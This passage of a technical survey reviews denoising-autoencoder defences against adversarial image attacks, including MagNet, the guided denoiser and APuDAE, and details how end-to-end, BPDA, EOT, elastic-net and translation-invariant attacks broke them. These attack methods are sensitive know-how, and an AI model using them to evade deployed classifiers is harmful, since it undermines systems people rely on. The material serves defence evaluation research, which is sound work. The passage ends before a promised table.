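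The full system combined the denoisers with a vote among several classifiers and repaired 93% of the adversarial images on both datasets. The vote alone repaired 89%.

Tests in which the attacker ignores the denoiser can also make a strong attack look weak. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack fooled the undefended classifier every time, while FGSM fooled it on 86% of images. After denoising, the classifier got 87% to 90% of the Carlini-Wagner images right but only 19% to 34% of the FGSM ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack makes the smallest change it can, so its images lie just across the boundary between two classes and a slight disturbance can push them back. FGSM always makes the largest change it is allowed. Even an attacker who knew nothing about the denoiser could make the Carlini-Wagner images harder to repair by raising κ, so that the classifier is more confident in its wrong answer.

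JPEG compression shows how misleading such results can be. *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested it on ImageNet photographs with PGD attacks that ignored the compression. At a budget of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, compression raised accuracy from 0.5% to 63.7%. But according to *Keep It Real* (2025), Shin and Song had already bypassed JPEG defences entirely by replacing the compression step with a differentiable version, so that gradients could pass through it. A denoising autoencoder is normally differentiable already, so the attacker doesn't need to build a replacement.

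### Larger images and lost detail

Results get worse as images become more complicated, even when the attack ignores the denoiser. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows clothes instead of digits. The 2019 defence of Sahay and colleagues retained 85.52% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 97.14% on MNIST. Against attacks from a substitute network, it retained 63.30% on Fashion-MNIST and 75.86% on MNIST. Clothes have textures and shades of grey that a denoiser can confuse with noise, while the digits are nearly black and white. Images in the two datasets have the same number of pixels, so size can't explain the gaps.

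The difference is larger on photographs. In tests by Chow and colleagues, FGSM changed MNIST pixels by about 0.3 and CIFAR-10 pixels by 0.016. Despite the smaller change to the photographs, the Gaussian denoiser recovered only 19% of them, compared with 82% of the digits. Small images are still commonly used in tests. For example, *Trans-defense* (2025) evaluated a denoiser based on the transformer, a more recent network design, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

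Niu and colleagues asked how good a denoiser would have to be to protect an ImageNet classifier. They used ResNet-152, a large image classifier with 79% accuracy on clean photographs. They deleted a random share of the attack's changes directly, instead of training a denoiser, so the original photograph was left untouched. With an FGSM budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, deleting half of the changes had almost no effect. Deleting 80% raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%.

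The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues offers a rough explanation for the 17% accuracy. A photograph has so many pixels that a small remnant of the attack is enough to fool the classifier. Keeping a fifth of the changes at size 8 should do about as much harm as changing every input value by 1.6. Without any defence, FGSM left ResNet-152 with 16.4% accuracy at a budget of 1 and 11% at a budget of 2, so 17% is close to what one would expect.

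Deleting changes at random is a pessimistic model of denoising, because a trained denoiser may remove the most harmful parts first. The plain denoising autoencoder that Liao and colleagues tested on ImageNet recovered much of the lost accuracy at a budget of 4. But many filters target only fine detail, on the assumption that the attack is concentrated there. Niu and colleagues found that accuracy reached 70% to 72% only when they deleted both fine and coarse parts of the attack.

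A real denoiser can't remove so much of the attack without also changing the photograph. It has only the attacked image to work from, and a slight variation in brightness could be part of the attack or part of someone's hair. Training on squared error pushes the network towards an average of the clean images that would fit its input, and this average is blurred wherever those images differ in detail. A more aggressive denoiser removes more of both the attack and the detail. Niu and colleagues built a network that compresses and reconstructs fine and coarse detail separately. It raised accuracy under defence-blind PGD at a budget of 8 from 0.0% to 53.7%, but lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 78.9% to 70%.

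Lost detail matters even more when a system has to locate objects as well as name them. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, tested YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on 999 photographs containing vehicles. The detector draws a box around each object, and a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) reaches a set threshold. Mean average precision, or mAP, combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. The main score averages mAP over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

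| Images | mAP, all thresholds | mAP, overlap of 0.5 | mAP, overlap of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2890 | 0.4860 | 0.3000 |
| With added noise | 0.1640 | 0.2780 | 0.1680 |
| After the autoencoder | 0.1700 | 0.3080 | 0.1600 |

The autoencoder recovered about 5% of the loss in the main score and 14% of the loss at the lenient threshold. At the strict threshold, it made detection worse. Song and colleagues attribute this to fine detail lost in reconstruction, which blurs the edges the detector needs to place a box precisely. Their autoencoder had a single convolutional layer in its encoder and halved the image's resolution before enlarging it again.

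The test was also unusual. Song and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on clean photographs, so it had never learned to remove noise of any kind. The "attack" was Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics, which they generated without using the detector's gradients. A denoiser trained on similar textures might do better. They give no score for clean photographs passed through the autoencoder, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining loss comes from leftover noise and how much from the blurring.

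## MagNet and the guided denoiser: two prominent claims and the attacks that followed

Two image defences from 2017 came with stronger claims than those in the studies above. Meng and Chen argued that MagNet would withstand a grey-box attacker. Liao and colleagues won a competition in which their denoiser was tested against other teams' attacks. Other researchers broke both defences within a year.

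### How MagNet works

MagNet has two parts. Its detectors reject inputs that look too different from ordinary data, and its reformer repairs whatever gets past them. Meng and Chen trained both parts only on clean images, so they didn't have to guess which attacks would come, and they left the classifier unchanged.

The simplest detector is an autoencoder with a threshold. An autoencoder that has learned to reproduce digits reproduces other things badly, so the reconstruction error

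E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖

gives a rough measure of how far x lies from the manifold of ordinary images. The detector rejects x when E(x) exceeds the threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold using clean images. On MNIST, each detector could wrongly reject at most 0.1% of them.

A small adversarial change may barely raise the reconstruction error, so for CIFAR-10 Meng and Chen added detectors that also use the classifier. These compare the classifier's probabilities for x with those for AE(x). The two should nearly agree on a clean image, because the autoencoder hardly changes it, but they can differ sharply on an attacked image even when E(x) is small. The detectors measure the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A classifier that puts almost all the probability on one class would hide the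 difference, so Meng and Chen divide its raw scores by 10 or 40 before turning them into probabilities.

The reformer is also an autoencoder, and its output goes to the classifier. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen trained it as a denoising autoencoder, with Gaussian noise of 0.025. For MNIST, they list a small penalty on the weights instead of noise, so that version is a plain autoencoder.

MagNet's reformer and detectors complement each other. The reformer can often undo the small changes made by a Carlini-Wagner attack with a low κ, and the detectors can catch the larger changes made with a high κ. MagNet is weakest at intermediate κ, where the changes are too large for the reformer to undo but still too small for the detectors to catch.

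### MagNet's reported results

Meng and Chen first tested attacks designed without regard to the defence. Where they tried two limits on perturbation size, the table shows results for the larger one. The DeepFool attack moves an image step by step towards the nearest boundary between classes.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
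| FGSM | 91.1% | 100.0% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Iterative FGSM, L∞ | 72.0% | 100.0% | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterative FGSM, L2 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

Clean accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

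Some of these attacks were very weak. The FGSM attack on MNIST used a perturbation size of 0.01, compared with the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues had used, and the undefended classifier still got 91.1% of the attacked digits right. MagNet also scored better on CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones, which is possible because rejecting an image counts as correct only if the image was attacked. The results against Carlini-Wagner attacks are more impressive, since those attacks fooled the undefended classifier every time.

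When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini-Wagner attack through the reformer, every example fooled it. Their answer to a grey-box attacker was to train several autoencoders and choose one at random when an input arrives. To keep the autoencoders from all learning the same thing, they trained them together on this loss:

L = Σᵢ MSE(x, AEᵢ(x)) − α · Σᵢ MSE(AEᵢ(x), A(x))

MSE is the mean squared error and A(x) is the average of all the autoencoders' outputs. The first sum penalises poor reconstructions. The second is subtracted, so the loss falls as each autoencoder's output moves away from the average.

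They tested eight such autoencoders on CIFAR-10, with the detectors switched off and κ set to 0. Accuracy was essentially zero when the defender used the autoencoder that the attacker had targeted, and above 90% with any of the other seven. Choosing at random gave about 81%, roughly what one would expect if the attacker guesses right one time in eight and otherwise has almost no effect.

This attacker targets only one autoencoder, and setting κ to 0 makes the examples less likely to transfer. Meng and Chen recognised that an attacker might instead look for a single image that fools the whole collection, but they expected this to become harder as the collection grew.

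### Breaking MagNet with copies of it

Carlini and Wagner (2017) carried out this attack under the grey-box rules in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*.

They began by training 32 autoencoders of their own to serve as stand-in detectors and reformers. The defender had 16 different ones. They then searched for one image x′ that would get past all of their own copies at once:

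minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ h(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0 )

The first term keeps the change to the image small. In the second, Rⱼ is the j-th reformer and h is the Carlini-Wagner loss from earlier, which is low when the classifier assigns the reformed image to the attacker's chosen class. In the third, Dⱼ is the j-th detector's score and τⱼ is its threshold, so the term is zero when every score is below its threshold. The constants c and d set the balance between the terms, and Carlini and Wagner found them by repeated search.

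Carlini and Wagner helped the images transfer by setting κ to 1 instead of 0 and by making their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%. An image that passed 32 strict detectors had a good chance of passing MagNet's more lenient ones. After 10,000 steps of gradient descent, they submitted the resulting images to the real MagNet.

| Dataset | System | Attack success | Mean L2 distortion |
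|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Bare classifier | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bare classifier | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

Each of these attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. MagNet raised the distortion needed by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 0.45 changes each colour value by about 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, too little to notice. Carlini and Wagner didn't tune the number of autoencoders, κ or the thresholds, and expected that tuning them would reduce the distortion further.

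The randomness failed because separately trained autoencoders share many weaknesses. An attack on 32 autoencoders at once has to exploit these shared weaknesses rather than one network's peculiarities, and the defender's autoencoders have those weaknesses too. Keeping MagNet's weights secret therefore gave little protection.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the CIFAR-10 version of MagNet from the published description because the released code didn't include it, so their version may differ somewhat from the original. On MNIST, they used Meng and Chen's own code and got almost the same result.

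The same short paper covers APE-GAN, a defence very similar to MagNet. Its preprocessing network comes from a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second can't distinguish from real ones. Its designers trained it to turn FGSM examples back into clean-looking images. Carlini and Wagner ran their usual attack through the preprocessing network and the classifier together. The attack succeeded every time, with mean distortion rising from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. The preprocessing network also made the damage worse, increasing the mean distortion of the attacked images from 4.3 to 5.8.

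They advised anyone claiming grey-box security to train a copy of the defence and attack that copy. Many studies instead transfer adversarial examples from the undefended classifier, which tests the defence against a much weaker attacker.

### Beating MagNet without knowing it is there

Carlini and Wagner's attack did not undermine MagNet's results against attackers unaware of the defence, because it relied on knowing that the defence used autoencoders. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) soon showed, in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, that MagNet could be bypassed without that knowledge, using examples computed on the undefended classifier alone.

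They used the elastic-net attack, which adds one term to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

minimise c · h(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β · ‖δ‖₁

The L1 norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. After each gradient step, the algorithm resets any pixel that has moved by β or less to its original value, and moves every other pixel back by β. This concentrates the changes in the pixels that matter most to the classifier. With β = 0, the method reduces to the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack.

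At the best settings, 90.2% of the elastic-net examples got through MagNet on MNIST, compared with 10% for the L2 attack. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 79.8% and 52%. The successful elastic-net examples had larger L2 distances, about 2.8 compared with about 1.5 on MNIST, so part of the gain may come from changing the images more. The L1 distances can't be used to check this, because several of those printed for MNIST are smaller than the L2 distances for the same images, which is mathematically impossible.

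Lu and colleagues couldn't reproduce MagNet's best published results, although Meng helped them with the training. This matters most on CIFAR-10, where the L2 attack succeeded against their version of MagNet about half the time, whereas Meng and Chen had reported accuracy above 80% against it at every κ they tried. The comparison is fairer on MNIST, where the L2 attack mostly failed against both teams' versions.

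Strengthening MagNet helped only partly. Adding two divergence detectors to the MNIST version cut the elastic-net attack's highest success rate from 90.2% to 55.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.4 percentage points. Giving the autoencoders 256 filters per layer instead of 3 improved the defence against the L2 attack but slightly weakened it against the elastic-net attack, which then succeeded 94.3% of the time. With both changes, the elastic-net attack still succeeded 66.3% of the time.

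### The guided denoiser and error amplification

Liao and colleagues worked on ImageNet photographs, and began by trying to build a better ordinary denoiser. To preserve fine detail, they replaced the standard autoencoder with a U-Net, a design with extra connections that carry detail directly from each encoder layer to the decoder layer of the same resolution. Their U-Net also estimates only the attacker's noise, which they subtract from the input:

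x̂ = x′ − D(x′)

This is easier than redrawing the photograph, and if the network outputs nothing, the photograph passes through unchanged.

The U-Net was much better than the plain autoencoder by the usual measure, average distance from the clean photographs. At a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, this distance was 0.0177 for the attacked photographs. The U-Net reduced it to 0.0140, while the plain autoencoder increased it to 0.0359. Yet against defence-blind attacks, the classifier got only 20.0% of the U-Net's outputs right, compared with 51.4% of the plain autoencoder's.

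To find out why, Liao and colleagues followed the leftover noise through the classifier. For each layer l they computed

Eₗ = ‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖ / ‖fₗ(x)‖

where fₗ is the layer's output, x the clean photograph and x̂ the denoised one. Averaged over 30 photographs, the leftover noise was small at the input but grew from layer to layer. By the top of the network it was nearly as disruptive as the original attack, and far more so than random noise. Liao and colleagues call this the error amplification effect. It fits the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

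Their remedy was to stop comparing pixels. The guided denoiser learns by minimising

L = ‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖₁

with the classifier's weights fixed, so training penalises whatever noise still affects the classifier's high layers. One version compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer ("features") and another compares the raw class scores. A further version trains the denoiser directly on the correct labels.

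The table gives accuracy on 10,000 photographs. "Known classifier" means the attacks used the protected classifier, alone or together with others. "Other classifier" means they used a network that was not used to train the denoiser. None of the attacks accounted for the denoiser. Ensemble adversarial training, the leading method at the time, trains the classifier itself on adversarial examples made with several networks.

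| Defence | Clean | Known classifier, budget 4 | Known classifier, budget 16 | Other classifier, budget 4 | Other classifier, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Guided by features | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
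| Guided by class scores | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Guided by labels | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

The denoiser guided by class scores recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to attacks with a perturbation budget of 4, and it lowered accuracy on clean photographs by only half a percentage point. It needed 30,000 training photographs, whereas ensemble adversarial training had used 1.2 million. It also worked on 250 object classes absent from its training data, and it protected a different classifier almost as well as a denoiser trained for that classifier did.

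The guided denoiser's outputs were further from the clean photographs, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images were. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser removed some of the attack and added helpful perturbations of its own. This looks more worrying in hindsight, because if the denoiser can push the classifier towards the right answer with small changes to the pixels, an attacker may also find it easy to make the denoiser push it towards a wrong one.

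### The competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest Google Brain ran in 2017, in which every defence faced every attack. The contest included 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones, and used 5,000 secret photographs with perturbation budgets from 4 to 16. Attackers couldn't query the defences or know which one they would meet.

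Liao and colleagues entered four feature-guided denoisers, each attached to its own classifier, and averaged the class scores. Two of the four classifiers had also undergone ensemble adversarial training, so the denoisers were not the only defence. The entry came first with an average accuracy of 95.3%, compared with 92.4% for the runner-up and 77.3% for the organisers' best baseline.

That average includes many weak attacks. After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues reported each defence's accuracy against the attack that hurt it most. The winner's was 11.8%, against an attack made by someone who knew nothing about its denoiser. The best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, belonged to the entry in 24th place. The worst case is more useful than the average because a real attacker would use the attack that works. A 2018 successor to the contest counted a photograph only if the defence classified it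 correctly under all 48 attacks. The winner scored 50.6%, according to *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

### Attacking the guided denoiser end to end

Two groups then ran the attack that Liao and colleagues had left out. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues first repeated the defence-blind test at a budget of 2 and got 75% accuracy, almost the same as without an attack. They then treated the denoiser and classifier as one network and ran PGD through both, which reduced accuracy to 0%. They noted that Gu and Rigazio had seen the same pattern on MNIST four years earlier.

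Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the denoiser using the code and trained weights that Liao and colleagues had released, so a faulty reimplementation cannot explain their results. Ordinary PGD with a perturbation budget of 4 reduced accuracy to 0%, and targeted attacks produced the chosen wrong label 100% of the time. They needed no special technique because the denoiser is differentiable and contains no randomness.

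### What each side had claimed

With MagNet there is little to argue about, since Carlini and Wagner beat it under the grey-box rules that Meng and Chen had set.

The guided denoiser is harder to judge, because the two sides meant different attackers by "white-box". Liao and colleagues claim in their abstract that it improves robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks, but their "white-box" attacks did not take the denoiser into account. Athalye and Carlini refuted the claim most readers would take from the abstract, that the denoiser also helps against attackers who know about it. They did not refute the narrower claim about attacks that ignore it, and the accuracies in the table above remain valid for the attacks that produced them. Uesato and colleagues' own attack was just as damaging, but they credited the guided denoiser with real progress against black-box attackers.

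Athalye and Carlini answer that the narrower claim isn't worth making. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini used an attacker unaware of the defence only to show that some defences failed even that test. Many published defences already pass it. Athalye and Carlini argue that a serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get around it. Even a black-box attacker may know what kind of defence is in use and lack only its parameters.

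They add that in their experience defences that fail white-box attacks tend to fail black-box ones too, but they ran no black-box attack on the guided denoiser. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, supplied one, and three of the four had helped to build the guided denoiser. They observed that defended systems rely on different parts of a photograph from ordinary classifiers, so an attack tuned to one classifier transfers badly. Their solution was to find a single change that works on many slightly shifted copies of the photograph. In practice this amounts to averaging each pixel's gradient with its neighbours' before taking a step:

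x′ = x + ε · sign( W ∗ ∇ₓ L(x, y) )

Here W ∗ stands for the averaging. The best version of the attack fooled eight defences, including the guided denoiser, 82% of the time on average. It did not use the defences' gradients or query them.

Despite these results, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes the guided denoiser as improving robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks. Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, acknowledged that attackers had broken the guided denoiser, and trained a new one by comparing features in a separate, ready-made network. Against PGD attacks that ignored the denoiser, the new one scored 83.0% on MNIST and 38.5% on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, slightly below the guided denoiser's 83.3% and 42.2%. Sivamani argued that the extra network would make an end-to-end attack difficult, but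 did not try one. That network is used only in training, so an attacker can compute gradients through the deployed denoiser and classifier without it.

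## Image denoisers whose authors attacked the whole system

An end-to-end attack may fail because the defence is good or because the attack is weak, and the reported accuracy doesn't show which. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that the attack is often too weak. The paper examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built for the specific defence. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen using well-known techniques, and found that most of the defences added no robustness.

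Several groups have attacked their own denoisers end to end, or nearly so, and their results are only as good as those attacks.

### Recognising a weak attack

Most attacks follow gradients, so a defence can stop them by making the gradients useless, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a preprocessing step rounds every pixel to black or white. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then can't find the adversarial examples, even though they still exist.

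When a step has no usable gradient, an attacker can substitute one. The backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards, but uses a similar, differentiable function when computing gradients backwards. A denoiser's output is close to its input, so the usual substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. In the notation of the chain rule, the exact gradient Jᵀ∇ℓ(g(x)) becomes

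∇ℓ(g(x))

This differs from a defence-blind attack, which uses ∇ℓ(x), because the attacker evaluates the classifier's gradient at the denoised image.

BPDA is a poor choice for a denoiser whose gradients work properly, because it replaces J with the identity. In the earlier three-input example, the true gradient led to a successful change of length 0.05. With BPDA, the attacker would never alter x₃ and would need a change of length 10, about 200 times larger.

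Randomness calls for a different remedy. If a defence makes a random choice r for each input, the gradient for one choice may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many choices:

∇ₓ E[L(fᵣ(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f_rᵢ(x), y)

Carlini and colleagues also recommend fixing the random choice and attacking that version first. If the attack fails even then, something is wrong with the attack.

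A reader who can't rerun the attack can still look for results that a competent attack would not produce:

- Robust accuracy stays level or rises as the budget grows. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so accuracy should fall.
- An iterative attack does less damage than a single-step one.
- Accuracy under attack equals or exceeds clean accuracy. The attacker is free to submit the image unchanged, so a well-run attack can't help the classifier, and if it does no harm at all it has probably failed.
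- An attacker with less information does better, for example by transferring images from another model.
- An attack with no limit on distance fails on some images. It should always succeed eventually, if only by turning the image into one from another class. The useful figure for such an attack is the size of the change it needed.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could still pass every check on their much longer list. The checks can reveal flaws in how a defence was tested, but passing them all doesn't prove that the test was sound.

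### Comparing types of autoencoder

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Defense Mechanisms based on AutoEncoder Reconstructions*, Hlihor, Volpi and Malagò asked which kind of autoencoder best withstands a white-box attack. They compared plain autoencoders with variational ones, in which the encoder outputs a bell curve for each internal value and the decoder works from a random sample from those curves. They trained ordinary, denoising and contractive versions of each type, the last with a penalty on sensitivity, using images of handwritten digits, clothes and Belgian traffic signs.

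For each combination, they ran a Carlini-Wagner attack against the autoencoder and classifier together, using 1,000 images and pulling the change back inside an L∞ budget at every step. The budgets ranged from 0.05 to 0.3 for digits and clothes, and from 0.005 to 0.03 for traffic signs.

Denoising clearly helped the plain autoencoder on images of digits and clothes, and the variational autoencoder on digits, but made little difference elsewhere. Increasing the standard deviation of the training noise from 0.1 towards 0.4 made the combined system more robust. This fits the earlier calculation that training on noise penalises the total size of the denoiser's Jacobian. The contractive penalty helped slightly in some cases and hurt in others.

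Hlihor and colleagues also tried adding extra noise to the variational autoencoders' internal values at test time. This improved accuracy under large perturbations but lowered it on clean images. The attack in this test may have been too weak. They switched off the random sampling while computing it because sampling would make the gradients noisy, but the deployed system does sample, so the appropriate attack would average over samples, as in EOT. They also set κ to 0, which makes it easy for random noise to undo the attack.

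The finding about training noise is more reliable for the plain denoising autoencoders, which use no randomness at test time. But it is based on one attack of 100 steps, and Hlihor and colleagues acknowledge that they used easy datasets and left out other strong attacks.

A master's thesis by Le (2022), *Emulated Autoencoder*, compared denoisers on running time as well as robustness, under grey-box and white-box attack. Le's own method, which involves no learning, shrinks the image and enlarges it again by interpolation, imitating the way an autoencoder compresses and reconstructs. Under attack, it averaged 85% of the score of a variational autoencoder, the best denoiser in the comparison, in 0.8% of the time. Following it with JPEG compression raised the white-box figure to about 94%, but took 75% of the variational autoencoder's time.

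These are ratios, so they don't show how robust any of the denoisers was. They suggest that much of what a trained denoiser achieves comes from discarding fine detail, which resizing does with almost no computation. Resizing is easy to differentiate, and a smooth change spread over many pixels passes through it nearly intact. But JPEG compression contains a rounding step, so the score for the combined method depends on how well the attacker gets round that step.

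### Purifying an image by gradient steps

A denoiser blurs images when it replaces them with its own output. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, proposed using it only as a guide. Their method, APuDAE, starts from a denoising autoencoder g that they trained on images with varying amounts of Gaussian noise. Like MagNet's detectors, APuDAE relies on attacked images having large reconstruction errors. Instead of rejecting such an image, it adjusts the image to reduce the error:

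xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α · ∇ₓ ‖xₖ − g(xₖ)‖²

After about 15 such steps, the adjusted image goes to the classifier. The best CIFAR-10 versions stop adjusting once the error falls to the average for clean training images, which protects clean images from needless smoothing. One of them also adds a little random noise at each step.

Against defence-blind attacks, this worked much better than using the denoiser's output directly. On CIFAR-10, the version with added noise scored 90.8% on clean images and 72.9% under BIM, the iterative form of FGSM. A single pass through the denoiser gave 79.0% and 36.7%.

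Kalaria and colleagues then designed two adaptive attacks. Attack A computes gradients through a single pass of the denoiser to approximate the whole purification procedure. Attack B searches for an image that fools the bare classifier and also has a low reconstruction error, so that the purifier changes it little.

| Dataset | Attack A, single pass | Attack A, APuDAE | Attack B, single pass | Attack B, APuDAE |
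|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79.9% | 89.1% | 81.5% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.9% | 68.0% | 27.5% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet | 13.4% | 53.6% | 31.2% | 40.7% |

The printed formula for attack A leaves out the denoiser, which would make the attack defence-blind. This is probably a misprint, because the attack reduced the single-pass denoiser's score on CIFAR-10 to 19.9%, well below the 36.7% it scored under a defence-blind attack.

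Neither attack goes through the procedure that APuDAE actually runs. Attack A targets a different and weaker defence and relies on transfer, while attack B computes the classifier's loss on the unpurified image. Kalaria and colleagues call the purification non-differentiable, but each step consists of ordinary differentiable operations. If J is the denoiser's Jacobian and changes little over one step, the step's own Jacobian is approximately

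I − 2α · (I − J)ᵀ(I − J)

An attacker can backpropagate through 15 of these steps as if they were 15 extra layers, which takes more memory and time but no new theory. BPDA with the identity needs less computation and suits this design because purification changes the image so little. Until someone runs these attacks, 50.7% on CIFAR-10 is only an upper bound.

The ImageNet results show a warning sign too. The version with random rotation and resizing scored 92.6% on clean photographs, 92.8% under BIM with a budget of 5 on the 0-to-255 scale, and 92.9% with a budget of 25, so the attack had essentially no effect at either budget. The attack was defence-blind, and Kalaria and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the classifier's top ten guesses.

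### Changing the defence after the attack

Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021), in *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, accepted that their denoisers fail against end-to-end attacks. On CIFAR-10, their denoising autoencoder had 87.80% accuracy under a defence-blind Carlini-Wagner attack and 7.35% under an end-to-end one. But the images that beat the denoiser mostly failed to fool other versions of the system. The undefended classifier got 89.83% of them right, and three other defences got between 80.57% and 83.82%.

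They therefore proposed choosing at random, for each input, among five options: no defence, the denoiser, a compression autoencoder, the denoiser followed by compression, and the denoiser's encoder alone. They also measured how much of an attack's effect is lost when the defender switches options. If an attack lowers accuracy by s against its intended target and by s′ against the replacement, the percentage lost is 100·(s − s′)/s. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on the CIFAR-10 denoiser, switching to no defence removes 99.25% of the effect.

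An attacker who knows the five options can target all of them at once. Mahfuz and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST by averaging the five systems' gradients.

| Attack on all five | No defence | Denoiser | Denoiser, then compression | Encoder alone | Compression alone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 82.8% | 76.7% | 79.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 79.8% |
| DeepFool | 30.5% | 17.4% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 40.9% | 28.0% |

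Their advice on building such a collection relies on the Carlini-Wagner row, where random switching looks effective. DeepFool, given the same information, left accuracy at only 28.0%. Neither attack had a distance limit, so both should have succeeded nearly every time. The high accuracies in the Carlini-Wagner row therefore show that the attack worked badly when they aimed it at several systems. An attacker would use DeepFool, or optimise over all the copies jointly, as Carlini and Wagner did against MagNet's randomly chosen autoencoders.

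On MNIST, PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25 barely affected the bare classifier, which still scored 97.42%. Run end to end at the same budget, PGD reduced the system with the denoiser to 53.46% and the version using only the encoder to 16.33%. As in the experiments of Gu and Rigazio, adding the denoiser made the system easier for an informed attacker to fool. On CIFAR-10, however, the system with the denoiser scored 57.00% in the same test, compared with 39.47% for the bare classifier. A denoiser can therefore raise or lower robustness. A stronger attack, end-to-end DeepFool, erased the CIFAR-10 gain, reducing the accuracy of the system with the denoiser to 7.35%.

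### Training the autoencoder on end-to-end attacks

The guided denoiser failed partly because its training examples came from attacks on the classifier alone. Two groups instead each trained an autoencoder on attacks against the denoiser and classifier together. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2019) presented AdvAE in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, and Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019) presented AAA in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*.

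Both start with a classifier that has learned from clean images, and freeze its weights. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of clean images and run PGD through the current autoencoder and the classifier together.
2. Pass the attacked images through the system and measure the classification loss.
3. Adjust the autoencoder's weights to reduce that loss.

As the autoencoder improves, PGD has to find new weaknesses, and those go into the next round of training. In symbols, with φ for the autoencoder's weights, training solves

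min over φ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(g_φ(x + δ)), y) ]

This is the same problem that Mądry and colleagues solve in adversarial training, except that only the autoencoder's weights may change. An end-to-end attacker sees one network f(g(x)), so freezing the later layers and training the earlier ones is adversarial training of part of that network. The formula does not require the autoencoder to output a clean image. For CIFAR-10, Li, Xiao and colleagues added a second term that penalises changes to clean images.

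The table compares the result with adversarial training of the classifier itself. The PGD budget was 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10. AAA used one autoencoder per dataset to protect all the classifiers listed for that dataset.

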